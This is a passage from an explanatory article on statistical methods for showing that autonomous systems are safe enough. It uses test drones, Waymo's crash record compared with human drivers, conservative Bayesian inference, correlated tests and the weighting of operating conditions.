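Many autonomous systems don't need such extreme reliability. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, for which a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 miles might be enough. Supporting that claim takes about 3,000 failure-free miles. Littlewood and Strigini note that human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk.

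### Stopping rules and repeated looks

Classical confidence depends on what the tester would have done if the results had been different. Suppose the company needs 59 clean flights in one condition, and after each failure it blames bad luck and restarts the count. A drone that fails on 5% of flights has a 4.8% chance of passing on any one attempt, but a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten. If the company never gives up, the drone will eventually pass, after about 390 flights and 20 failures on average, and the claim of 95% confidence will be worthless.

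Checking results during the test doesn't reduce confidence if a single failure ends the test for good, because the drone still cannot pass before flight 59, but it does if the drone gets another chance to pass at each check. Suppose the company accepts the drone if it has no failures after 59 flights, and otherwise keeps testing and accepts it with one failure after 93 flights or two after 124. Each rule alone would pass a drone with a 5% failure rate at most 5% of the time. Used in sequence, the rules pass it 9% of the time, so the confidence is 91%, not 95%.

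Bayesian confidence does not depend on the stopping rule. Suppose the drone flew 100 times and failed only on the last flight. If the company had planned 100 flights, its classical confidence in the 5% limit would be 96.3%. If it had planned to fly until the first failure, that confidence would be 99.4%. With a uniform prior, the probability that the drone meets the limit is 96.4% under either plan. The stopping rule changes the probability of the data only by a factor that is the same for every failure rate, and that factor cancels in Bayes' rule.

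This works only if the assessor counts every flight. A company that reported its final 59 clean flights and left out the 330 before them would mislead a Bayesian just as badly. An assessor who counts every flight and stops as soon as the posterior reaches 95% will be right at least 95% of the time if the prior matches how common good and bad systems are. If the prior is too optimistic, checking often gives a bad system more chances to be accepted during a lucky run.

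### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo's driverless cars have covered about the distance in the RAND calculation. In a September 2026 update, Waymo (2026) reported over 270 million miles through June, with 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from its human benchmark. The rates on its data page imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. Across its five cities combined, the differences in injury crashes, airbag crashes and crashes with serious injury or death are all statistically significant by Waymo's criterion, a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero.

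The reduction in injury crashes is significant in all nine crash types that Waymo lists. The reduction in airbag crashes is significant in all except head-on crashes (9, against 13 expected) and secondary crashes (19, against 30 expected).

Waymo also lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The same percentage means very different things in the three cities, as one can see by multiplying each city's mileage by its human crash rate:

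| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Observed | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0 | about 0.004% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | about 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | about 15% |

In June, Waymo called Atlanta "a clear illustration" of consistent safety. Its cars had driven only 5.4 million miles there by then, and at the benchmark rate, 1.2 serious crashes would be expected over that distance. Drivers no safer than the average human would have had a 30% chance of being in no serious crashes. Atlanta's lower rates of injury and airbag crashes were much stronger evidence because they were already statistically significant.

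Waymo repeatedly analyses a growing set of data. In March, Waymo (2026) published an analysis of 170 million miles, followed by 220 million in June and 271 million in September. The company says it publishes its benchmarks in advance and evaluates an outcome once it calculates that there may be enough miles to detect a difference. Timing an analysis by mileage leaves less room to choose a moment when the results happen to look good. Repeated analysis could not plausibly explain 182 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,023, but it could matter for an outcome close to the threshold.

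The confidence intervals reflect chance variation in the crash counts, but an unsuitable human benchmark could bias the result no matter how many miles the cars drive. Waymo also pools data from different versions of its software and hardware, so the rates are averages across those versions.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made a comparison using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering several companies. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads, cases where the automation was off, and events that did not count as crashes, which left 736 crashes. They then read each crash's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police.

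The researchers answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. Those cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish their mileage (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

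Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes. If we treat the human rate there as exact, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 88% lower to nearly four times as high. San Francisco had 25 crashes, which is enough to make a reduction likely, but it could be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

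The comparison also depends on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, which includes its adjustments for location and unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS use 1.27, based on police reports from the whole urban area, and leave out Waymo crashes that they think a person would not have reported. Across all cities, their injury rates for both Waymo's cars and human drivers are less than half of Waymo's figures, so the estimated reductions are almost the same, at 81% and 82%. This agreement is reassuring because the two methods handle unreported crashes quite differently.

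The researchers acknowledge that deciding which crashes a person would have reported is subjective, and they counted every "maybe" against Waymo to be cautious. Injuries are also hard to compare because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which left fewer people to be injured. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, but the researchers could not adjust for this because they had no mileage by speed limit. They caution that the results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to operate.

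### Fatal crashes

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them as a separate category. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas law firm's review of federal reports and police accounts, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars through August 2026. Those records do not establish that a Waymo car caused a death.

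The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light when an SUV hit the queue from behind at high speed, killing one person in a six-car pile-up. The second happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. According to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a Waymo was slowing to turn into a car park when a motorcycle hit its rear corner. Another car then struck the fallen rider. The third happened in Dallas in August 2026. Police told FOX 4 that a car hit a man crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo travelling the other way (*Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*).

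The Dallas crash is not counted here because it happened after the June cut-off and outside the five cities covered by Waymo's mileage. The fleet had two fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles that are counted, so it has not met RAND's condition of 275 million miles without a fatality. At RAND's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would average about three deaths over that distance and have a 43% chance of two or fewer. This comparison gives only 57% confidence that Waymo's rate is below the human one.

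RAND's rate is a poor match, however, because it covers deaths on all American roads, including rural roads and freeways. The IIHS data are a closer match, with 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes, regardless of fault, over 222 billion non-freeway miles in the same urban areas. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes in its first 50 million miles, so having none shows little. Over 271.3 million miles it would be expected to have six, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. Confidence that Waymo's rate is lower then rises to 94%, although the calculation applies a rate from four cities in 2021–24 to later years and to Atlanta.

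The title of Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, still holds for deaths, although the evidence leans in Waymo's favour. It is hard to defend for injury crashes on the streets these studies cover.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an October 2025 incident in which a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo, and the company's safety comparison excludes crashes without contact to match how police records count vehicles. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports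 that the state halted the company's freeway driving in November 2026 after its cars had difficulty around construction zones on Highway 101.

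## Prior beliefs and conservative Bayesian inference

Evidence about serious harm tends to be a long record with very few failures, such as Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271 million miles. With so few failures, the probability that a claim is true depends heavily on the prior. Even the uniform and Jeffreys priors, which statisticians regard as neutral, can give different probabilities. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which some regulatory guidance suggests, puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does.

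Before the drone's first flight, the uniform prior gives it a 5% chance of meeting the customer's 5% limit in a given condition, and the Jeffreys prior gives it 14%. After 50 clean flights, these chances rise to 93% and 98%, so the remaining doubt is three times as large under the uniform prior. The chance that the next flight fails is then 1 in 52 with the uniform prior and 1 in 102 with the Jeffreys prior. To be 95% confident that a driverless car has a lower fatality rate than human drivers, an assessor needs 275 million fatality-free miles with the uniform prior and 176 million with the Jeffreys prior.

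The priors matter this much because a clean record can rule out high failure rates but hardly distinguishes between low ones. A drone that fails once in 1,000 flights has a 95.1% chance of completing 50 without failure, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 99.5% chance. Among rates well below 1/*n*, the posterior therefore has almost the same shape as the prior. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which concerns faults that disable several components at once, expresses the expected failure rate as a weighted average:

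$$\frac{u\,v + T\,(M/T)}{u+T}$$

Here *v* is the failure rate expected beforehand, *u* is the weight given to that expectation, and *M* is the number of failures observed in time *T*. If *M* is zero, the estimated rate is *v* multiplied by *u*/(*u* + *T*), so doubling *v* doubles the estimate.

A prior with a sensible average can still produce misleading intervals. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) considers an analyst who expects a rate of about 1 in 1,000 and picks a Beta(0.01, 9.99) prior, which has exactly that average. About 90% of this prior's weight lies below one in a million, and a small chance of much higher rates pulls the average up. Even when the true rate was 1 in 1,000, the resulting intervals contained it only about 10% of the time.

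### Searching every prior that fits

An assessor who has to supply a complete prior will usually pick a convenient distribution, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this adds assumptions nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Among the priors that fit those beliefs, the calculation then uses the one that gives the claim the least support.

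For a driverless car, Zhao and colleagues use two beliefs about its fatality rate θ:

$$\Pr(\theta \le \varepsilon) = a, \qquad \Pr(\theta \ge p_l) = 1$$

The first is a confidence *a* that the car meets an engineering goal ε, which is stricter than the claim the assessor wants to make. The second is a floor *p*ₗ, the lowest rate possible with current technology. The floor is above zero because a tyre can burst on a highway however good the software is. In the main example, the goal is a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate of 10.9 deaths per billion miles, and the floor is one death in 10¹⁵ miles.

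Infinitely many priors satisfy these two conditions, but Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst one can be found by searching only priors concentrated on two rates. First, they divide the possible rates into those that meet the goal, those that miss the goal but still satisfy the claim θ ≤ *p*, and those that violate the claim. They can replace the spread of rates within each range with a single rate that gives the data the same probability. Any weight in the middle range helps the claim, and the assessor's beliefs don't require any weight there, so the worst prior has all of that weight above *p* instead.

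That leaves a weight of *a* on a good car and 1 − *a* on a bad one, and the last step is to place them. If the record is clean, the worst good car sits exactly at ε, because among good cars it is the least likely to have stayed clean. The worst bad car sits just above *p*, because a car that only just violates the claim is the bad car most likely to have got through the test. After *n* clean miles, the probability that the claim is true is at least

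$$\frac{a(1-\varepsilon)^n}{a(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-a)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident in the goal and wants to claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Out of 1,000 imaginary designs, 900 are 100 times safer than a human and 100 are very slightly worse. Over 69 million miles, about 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones would have no fatal crash. The good designs make up 95% of those 940.

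Solving the formula for the mileage needed to reach confidence *c* gives, when the rates are small,

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-a)}{(1-c)\,a}$$

With *c* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or 0.747. Dividing this by *p* − ε, which is 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, gives 69 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% confident that the system meets the goal, the logarithm rises to 5.14 and the requirement to 476 million miles. An assessor who starts at even odds needs 273 million miles, almost the same as the 275 million under RAND's classical method. The conservative calculation can require less testing than the classical one because it includes evidence gathered before the road test.

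The same approach reduces the testing needed to support modest claims. With 90% prior confidence that the offshore inspection vehicle meets a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, it needs 830 failure-free miles instead of about 3,000 to support its limit of one failure in 1,000 miles.

However, no amount of clean driving can support a claim stricter than the goal. Suppose the assessor who is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human wants to claim that it is 200 times safer. The stated beliefs allow a prior in which every good car is exactly 100 times safer and none is better. Under that prior the claim has a probability of zero, which no data can raise. Supporting a slightly weaker claim, that the rate is within 10% of the goal, takes 69 billion clean miles, compared with 25 billion under the classical method. To support a claim stricter than the goal, the assessor needs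 evidence for a further belief, such as 50% confidence in a stricter goal.

### What one death does

If the car has had fatal crashes, (1 − θ)ⁿ becomes θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ in the calculation, where *k* is the number of deaths, and the worst prior also changes. The next table shows the miles needed for 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues chose the cases in the last two rows, and the second row applies their formula to the original claim.

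| Claimed limit, deaths per billion miles | Deaths seen | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | CBI, 90% confident in the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9 (human rate) | 0 | 275 million | 176 million | 69 million |
| 10.9 (human rate) | 1 | 435 million | 358 million | 1.56 billion |
| 4.12 | 1 | 1.15 billion | 948 million | 3.88 billion |
| 8.72 | 43 | 6.40 billion | 6.33 billion | 78.9 billion |

Under conservative Bayesian inference, one death raises the mileage needed to support a claim that a car matches human drivers from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion. A car that had a fatal crash just after completing 69 million clean miles would need about 1.49 billion more to support the claim again. For cars with extremely long clean records, the extra mileage needed after a fatal crash levels off at 1/ε, about 9.2 billion miles.

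Zhao and colleagues also list classical figures of 243 million miles for one death and 4.97 billion for 43. These are lower than the Bayesian figures partly because they are the mileages needed to claim that a car with that many deaths is safer than a human driver, which is easier than meeting the stricter limits of 4.12 and 8.72.

The conservative figures jump because, after a death, the worst case puts a good car at the floor instead of the goal. At the floor, the probability of a fatal crash in a billion miles is one in a million, so a single death is very strong evidence that the car isn't a good one. The floor affects the figures only after a death. Raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would cut the 1.56 billion miles to 920 million.

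The choice of floor can greatly change the conclusion drawn from Waymo's record. Waymo's cars were in two fatal crashes, compared with about six expected at the IIHS human rate. Suppose an assessor was 90% confident, before seeing this record, that the cars would be in fatal crashes at most half as often as human drivers. The worst-case probability that Waymo's rate is below the human rate is then less than one in 100 billion with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, 25% with a floor at a hundredth of the human rate, and 95% with a floor at a tenth of it.

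The lowest of those floors makes no sense for a count that includes crashes regardless of fault, since even a perfect driver can be hit from behind at a red light. A tenth may be reasonable, but the assessor would have to justify it before seeing the crash data, because setting the floor afterwards would let them choose the result.

### Worst for one question only

The prior that is worst for one question may be too optimistic for another. Suppose the drone's engineers think it equally likely that the drone does or doesn't meet a goal of failing on at most 1% of flights in one condition, and it then completes 50 flights there without a failure. For the claim that it meets the customer's 5% limit, the worst prior is one under which a drone that misses the goal fails on just over 5% of flights, and the claim then has a probability of 89%. For the chance that the next flight fails, the worst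 prior has such a drone failing on about 3.5% of flights, because one that failed more often would probably have failed already. The chance that the next flight fails is then 1.54%.

An engineer who used the second prior for the first question would be 100% certain that the drone meets the limit, because that prior has no weight above 5%. Using the first prior for the second question gives a 1.45% chance of failure, which is too low. Zhao and colleagues point out that such mistakes always make the result too optimistic, since no prior that fits the beliefs can give a more pessimistic result than the correct worst-case prior.

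In their 2025 paper on collections of inference problems, Salako and Muhammad work out the worst-case probability that software will handle its next *m* demands without failing. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into ranges and states a probability for each one. Salako and Muhammad show that, of all the priors that agree with those probabilities, the one giving the lowest chance of success concentrates each range's probability at a single point, and they give equations that locate the points. If the assessor keeps dividing a full prior into narrower ranges, the worst case converges to the ordinary Bayesian answer.

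They use this method to measure how much the shape of a uniform prior contributes. One assessor uses the whole uniform curve. The other knows only how much of the curve's weight lies below 1 in 1,000,000, between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Both want a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will succeed.

| Failures seen | Demands needed, full uniform prior | Demands needed, three ranges only |
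|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

With no failures, the smooth curve between those points reduces the required testing by a factor of ten. This reduction would be justified if the assessor had evidence for the curve, but people often choose a uniform prior because they have no such evidence.

An assessor who states only two ranges is in a worse position. After a single failure, the worst-case probability of future success is zero and stays there however many demands succeed. This is because the prior could place all of the lower range's probability on a failure rate of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out, and the upper range's probability close to certain failure. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this result is too pessimistic. They argue that it shows the assessor's evidence was too weak, and that the assessor needs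 grounds for believing both that the software is very reliable and that it isn't perfect.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

The assessor no longer has to supply a whole curve, but the amount of testing needed depends heavily on the one remaining number, *a*. Raising *a* from 10% to 90% removes 407 million miles of testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the car's separate safety subsystem, which may only bring the car to a safe stop and so may be simple enough to verify by conventional methods. The assessor would ask what fraction of similar subsystems, verified in the same way, turned out to have no safety faults after long use. Doubts about the quality of those data would lower *a*, and failure-free simulation would raise it.

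In their 2026 study of safety monitors, Salako and Muhammad add formal interviews with experts, who might say how surprised they would be by various patterns of success and failure. Nuclear risk analysts have used such interviews for quantities they could not measure well. The evidence may not point to one correct value of *a*, so Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every value that someone could reasonably defend.

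A track record seems unlikely to justify 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Showing directly that even one earlier model met that goal would take about 27 billion fatality-free miles, roughly 100 times Waymo's total. The confidence would have to come from arguments about the design, and Zhao and colleagues accept that more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs.

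The formula can reduce the problem, because a less ambitious safety goal adds surprisingly few test miles. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is ten times safer than a human needs 76 million clean miles to claim that it is at least as safe as a human. An assessor who is 90% confident that it is twice as safe needs 137 million. Both figures are well below 275 million, and these weaker beliefs are much easier to defend.

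The falling number of times that safety drivers take over from test cars is another possible source of prior confidence, but Zhao and colleagues warn against treating this trend as a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes miss a danger. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and pay less attention, which would reduce takeovers without making anyone safer. And a long downward trend doesn't guarantee that the latest software update is an improvement. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's takeover records and could forecast later takeovers. They would accept a forecast as a source of prior confidence only if the model predicted genuinely hazardous situations and its past forecasts made with, say, 99% confidence had been right about 99% of the time.

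### Tests that may not be independent

All these calculations assume that each mile or flight is an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this without having to reject it. They add a second unknown, λ, which is the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals the failure rate θ, the trials are independent. If it is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. The probability of *n* clean tests in a row becomes

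$$(1-\theta)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,\theta}{1-\theta}\right)^{n-1}$$

In the extreme case, λ = 1, the probability of a test without failures is 1 − θ however long the test lasts. A drone with a 5% failure rate would have a 95% chance of completing 50 flights without failure, and the same chance of completing 50,000, because every flight would repeat the result of the first.

Salako and Zhao tried three priors for software with an expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and gave each a 5% chance that successes cluster and a 5% chance that they alternate with failures more than independent trials would. Under independence, the assessor's confidence that the software met the 1 in 10,000 limit approached certainty as the failure-free record grew. With the doubts about independence included, the worst-case confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. The fall came entirely from the possibility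 of clustering, and the possibility of alternation had almost no effect.

In a baseline example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, the assessor is 75% confident that the software fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands and wants to claim a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the tests are independent, about 20,500 failure-free tests give 95% confidence in that claim. With a 5% chance of clustering, confidence peaks at about 90% after 36,000 failure-free tests, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 9% after 500,000. By then, even software with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would almost certainly have failed at least once, so the most likely explanation is that something is preventing failures from showing up.

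The tests may all be easy, for example, or the program that checks the results may be missing failures. An assessor can test such explanations, for instance by planting a known fault to see whether the tests catch it, but running more of the same tests will not help.

Confidence does not fall in this way if the software might have no faults, because fault-free software would also produce an endless record without failures. For the reactor protection system with a 70% chance of having no faults, confidence rises to 93% and stays there, even with the same 5% doubt about clustering.

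A few failures can also help, because a failure among many successes proves that the results are not all the same, and enough clean tests afterwards can bring the assessor close to certainty. But each failure greatly increases the number of clean tests needed. If isolated failures occur when the assessor's doubt about clustering is at least as large as their confidence in the goal, the worst-case confidence is zero and stays zero.

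Assuming independence is therefore not always badly wrong. The two calculations stay close for longer when the assessor starts with strong confidence in the software and little doubt about the tests.

### Records that leave out the type of failure

Many operating records show that a system failed but not how. In their 2026 study, Salako and Muhammad ask whether an assessor can use such records safely. Their example is a safety monitor whose failure rate is its rate of false alarms plus its rate of missed dangers.

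They compare four assessors who are all 90% confident that the monitor's failure rate is at most 1.09 in 10 billion decisions, and who all want 95% confidence in a looser limit. Two see only the total number of failures, and the other two also see the type of each failure. Within each pair, one sets a floor only on the total failure rate, while the other sets a separate floor of 10⁻¹⁵ on each type of error.

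As long as the monitor doesn't fail, all four need the same number of clean decisions. If it fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions, they need very different numbers to regain their confidence:

| Floor | Type of failure unknown | Type of failure known |
|---|---|---|
| On the total only | about 10 billion | no number is enough |
| On each type of error | about 10 billion | about 10 trillion |

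Assessors who don't know which type of failure occurred recover their confidence much sooner than those who do. Suppose the failure was a false alarm, and the assessor knows this. If the assessor has set a floor only on the total, the stated beliefs allow a prior in which good monitors sometimes miss dangers but never raise false alarms. Under that prior, one false alarm proves that the monitor is not good. A floor on each type makes a false alarm from a good monitor extremely unlikely instead of impossible, so confidence can recover, but very slowly. An assessor who doesn't know the type can only treat the failure as one that a good monitor might have made.

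An assessor with a coarse record can therefore do a conservative calculation correctly and still be too optimistic. The result is guaranteed to be conservative for every prior that fits the stated beliefs, but the guarantee doesn't cover evidence the calculation leaves out. Salako and Muhammad give the same explanation for Popov's finding that CBI can be less cautious than a model that includes a vehicle's separate operating modes.

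When two failures are of unknown type, the proposed remedy is to work out the worst case for two false alarms, for two missed dangers and for one of each, and use the lowest answer. This is safe because, under any single prior, the answer from a record that omits the failure types is a weighted average of the answers for the three possibilities, so it cannot be below the lowest of them. The remedy is useful only if the assessor can justify a lower bound on each type of error, because with a lower bound on the total alone, the lowest answer is always zero.

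The trillions in this comparison come from hypothetical scenarios with extremely low floors, and Salako and Muhammad say they did not calibrate their targets to the hazards of a whole vehicle. Evidence that a monitor makes both kinds of error at higher rates would justify higher floors and make the gap much smaller.

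## Weighting operating conditions by how often they occur

Most of the calculations so far use the same failure rate for every mile or flight, whether on a clear afternoon or in fog at dusk. If the rate varies with the conditions, an operator needs the average for their own mission. That average is the weighted sum from earlier, in which each condition's failure probability θ_c is multiplied by its share *w_c* of the mission's flights.

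With a uniform prior, the expected failure rate after *k* failures in *n* flights is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the drone, this is 1/52, or 1.9%, in each of the eleven conditions without failures and 4/22, or 18.2%, in strong wind with fog at dusk. The expected rate for a whole mission therefore depends only on the share of its flights in strong wind with fog at dusk.

| Share of flights in strong wind with fog at dusk | Expected failure rate |
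|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| 3.5% (the test programme's share) | 2.5% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 5.2% |

The expected rate passes the customer's 5% limit when the share reaches about 19%.

Each θ_c is uncertain, so the mission's rate is too. To estimate its distribution, a computer can draw a rate for each condition from its Beta distribution, take the weighted sum, and repeat this thousands of times. If the rates are independent, the variance of the mission's rate is the sum of each condition's variance multiplied by *w_c*². With 10% of flights in the hard condition and the rest spread evenly, the mission's rate has a mean of 3.5% and a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, and it has about a 93% chance of being below 5%. The hard condition contributes 71% of the variance, so more test flights there would reduce the uncertainty most.

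The shares may also be uncertain. Because they add up to one, statisticians usually describe this uncertainty with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. Each condition has a parameter *a_c* that works like a count of past flights there. The expected share is *a_c* divided by the total of all the parameters, and each new flight adds one to the parameter for its condition. Suppose the operator's 10% is no more reliable than a log of 20 flights, two of them in the hard condition. The expected failure rate is still 3.5%, but its standard deviation rises from 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points.

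### Popov's case against one pooled rate

Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, applies this model to driverless cars and argues that assessors should probably avoid using a single pooled rate. His premise is that the chance of an accident per mile depends on the conditions, and he cites crash records that differ markedly with the weather. He adds that the mix of conditions changes over a car's life, from one car to another, and between a test programme and later service.

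A pooled calculation uses only the total miles and total accidents, so two records with the same totals produce the same answer, even if one comes from quiet motorways and the other from crowded streets in the rain. Popov concludes that testing a car mainly on easy roads can produce an optimistic figure, with nothing in the calculation to indicate the problem.

People who pool test miles across conditions usually reply that those miles are typical of future driving. Popov calls this a strong assumption that is hard to justify and even harder to enforce. He shows that a pooled figure can be optimistic, but not that it usually is, since a car tested on unusually hard roads would get a pessimistic figure.

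### When test miles are evidence of future use

Popov illustrates the argument with an invented car that has five operating conditions. The assessor starts with a Beta distribution for the accident rate in each condition and a Dirichlet distribution for the profile, with parameters 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10. Five cars of this type then drive 100 miles each without an accident. They drive 127 of those miles in condition 1, for example, which changes its distribution from Beta(2, 299) to Beta(2, 426). Popov also adds the miles to the profile, so the parameter for condition 1 rises from 10 to 137.

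| Condition | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | Accidents per 1,000 miles, after | Clean miles | Share of driving, before | Share of driving, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 | 4.67 | 127 | 10% | 22.8% |
| 2 | 2.49 | 2.16 | 123 | 10% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 109 | 40% | 24.8% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 76 | 30% | 17.7% |
| 5 | 2.49 | 2.15 | 65 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Weighted average | 2.29 | 2.45 | 500 | | |

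The expected accident rate falls in every condition, but the average across conditions rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles. The cars drove more in condition 1, the most dangerous, than the assessor had expected, so the calculation raises the expected share of future driving in that condition. The change in the mix of conditions alone would have raised the average to 3.06, but the accident-free record lowers it to 2.45.

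Suppose instead that the mission fixes the profile, because the cars will serve known routes at known hours. The shares then stay at their original values, and the same 500 accident-free miles lower the average to 1.95 per 1,000 miles, or 0.00195 per mile. Even with one accident in condition 1 and another in condition 2, the average would have stayed at 2.29 per 1,000 miles.

Letting test miles change the profile can also make a car look much too safe. If the cars had driven all 500 clean miles in condition 3, the safest, the results would be as follows:

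| Where the 500 clean miles took place | Profile updated with the test miles | Profile fixed by the mission | One pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Popov's example | 2.45 | 1.95 | about 2.0 |
| All in condition 3 | 1.19 | 2.16 | about 2.0 |

A company could nearly halve its estimated accident rate by testing only on its easiest roads, if the assessor counted those miles as evidence of future use. The pooled rate is the same in both rows because it doesn't depend on where the cars drove. With a fixed profile, the pooled rate is slightly too high for the cars in Popov's example and too low for those that drove only in condition 3.

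Whether test miles belong in the profile depends on why the vehicle drove them. Trips that paying passengers choose are evidence of where the service will send its cars, at least while its area and hours stay the same. If a test team spends a month driving in fog to learn how the vehicle handles it, those miles don't show how often customers will travel in fog, but they should still update the failure rate in fog.

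Popov also compares how confident one can be under each model that the accident rate is at most 2 per 1,000 miles. Before the drive, that confidence is 41%. Afterwards, it is 56% with a pooled rate and 36% with separate conditions and the updated profile. With separate conditions and a fixed profile, it would be a little under 60%.

He reports 54% for conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the worst-case method described earlier, and concludes that CBI isn't always conservative. But his figures are not true worst cases. He gets 93% for a limit of 3 per 1,000, when the worst case can't exceed the 91% from the full pooled prior, which is one of the priors CBI has to consider. He starts with 82% confidence that the car meets this limit, but then treats every car that meets it as having only 1 accident per 1,000 miles. In the worst case those cars are exactly at the limit, so the clean miles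 add nothing and the confidence stays at 82%. For the limit of 2 per 1,000 it stays at 41%. Both are higher than the 76% and 36% from his own model, so he is still right that applying CBI to pooled miles gives no protection if the mix of conditions gets worse.

One profile for a whole fleet can also hide differences between vehicles. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes recording each car's own mix of conditions but taking the accident rates from the whole fleet. In one example, two cars each drove 100 miles, one with 7 of them in condition 1 and the other with 45. The fleet's rates give them 1.89 and 2.57 expected accidents per 1,000 miles. An estimate based only on the second car's own 100 miles would be 3.00. With separate estimates for each car, the maker could warn or stop just the cars whose use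 breaks the safety claim, instead of recalling them all. The evidence for the method consists of invented examples, because the accident databases Popov examined from the United States, Britain and Germany lacked the necessary detail.

### Sharing evidence between conditions

Popov's model learns about each condition only from driving in that condition. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard disks in data centres, describes the alternatives. It covers roughly one hundred disk models, whose failure rates differ by more than a factor of ten. Complete pooling gives them all one rate, which depends on the mix of models the company owned. With no pooling, a disk model that had 2 failures in its first 100 disk-years gets a very uncertain estimate of 2% a year, and a new one gets no estimate. Partial pooling uses a hierarchical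 model. Like the earlier model with a shared mean, it treats the individual rates as draws from one population, which the data also help to estimate.

Suppose a disk model has had 2 failures where the fleet's average rate would predict 1. From this record alone, we would estimate that it fails at twice the average rate. If disk models' failure rates typically differ from the average by about half, the study's gamma distribution has a precision of 4, and the estimate becomes (4 + 2)/(4 + 1), or 1.2 times the average. The 4 matters less as the record grows. In years held back for checking, partial pooling forecast failures far better than complete pooling.

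Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies the same idea to insurance for driverless cars, using 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. In a simplified version of the model, the weight given to a city's own record is

$$Z = \frac{N\tau^2}{N\tau^2+1}$$

where *N* is the city's number of crashes and τ measures how much rates differ between cities. The rest of the weight goes to the average across cities. If cities typically differ by about 10% (τ = 0.1), a city with 100 crashes gets a weight of one half. If they differ by about 50%, it gets 0.96.

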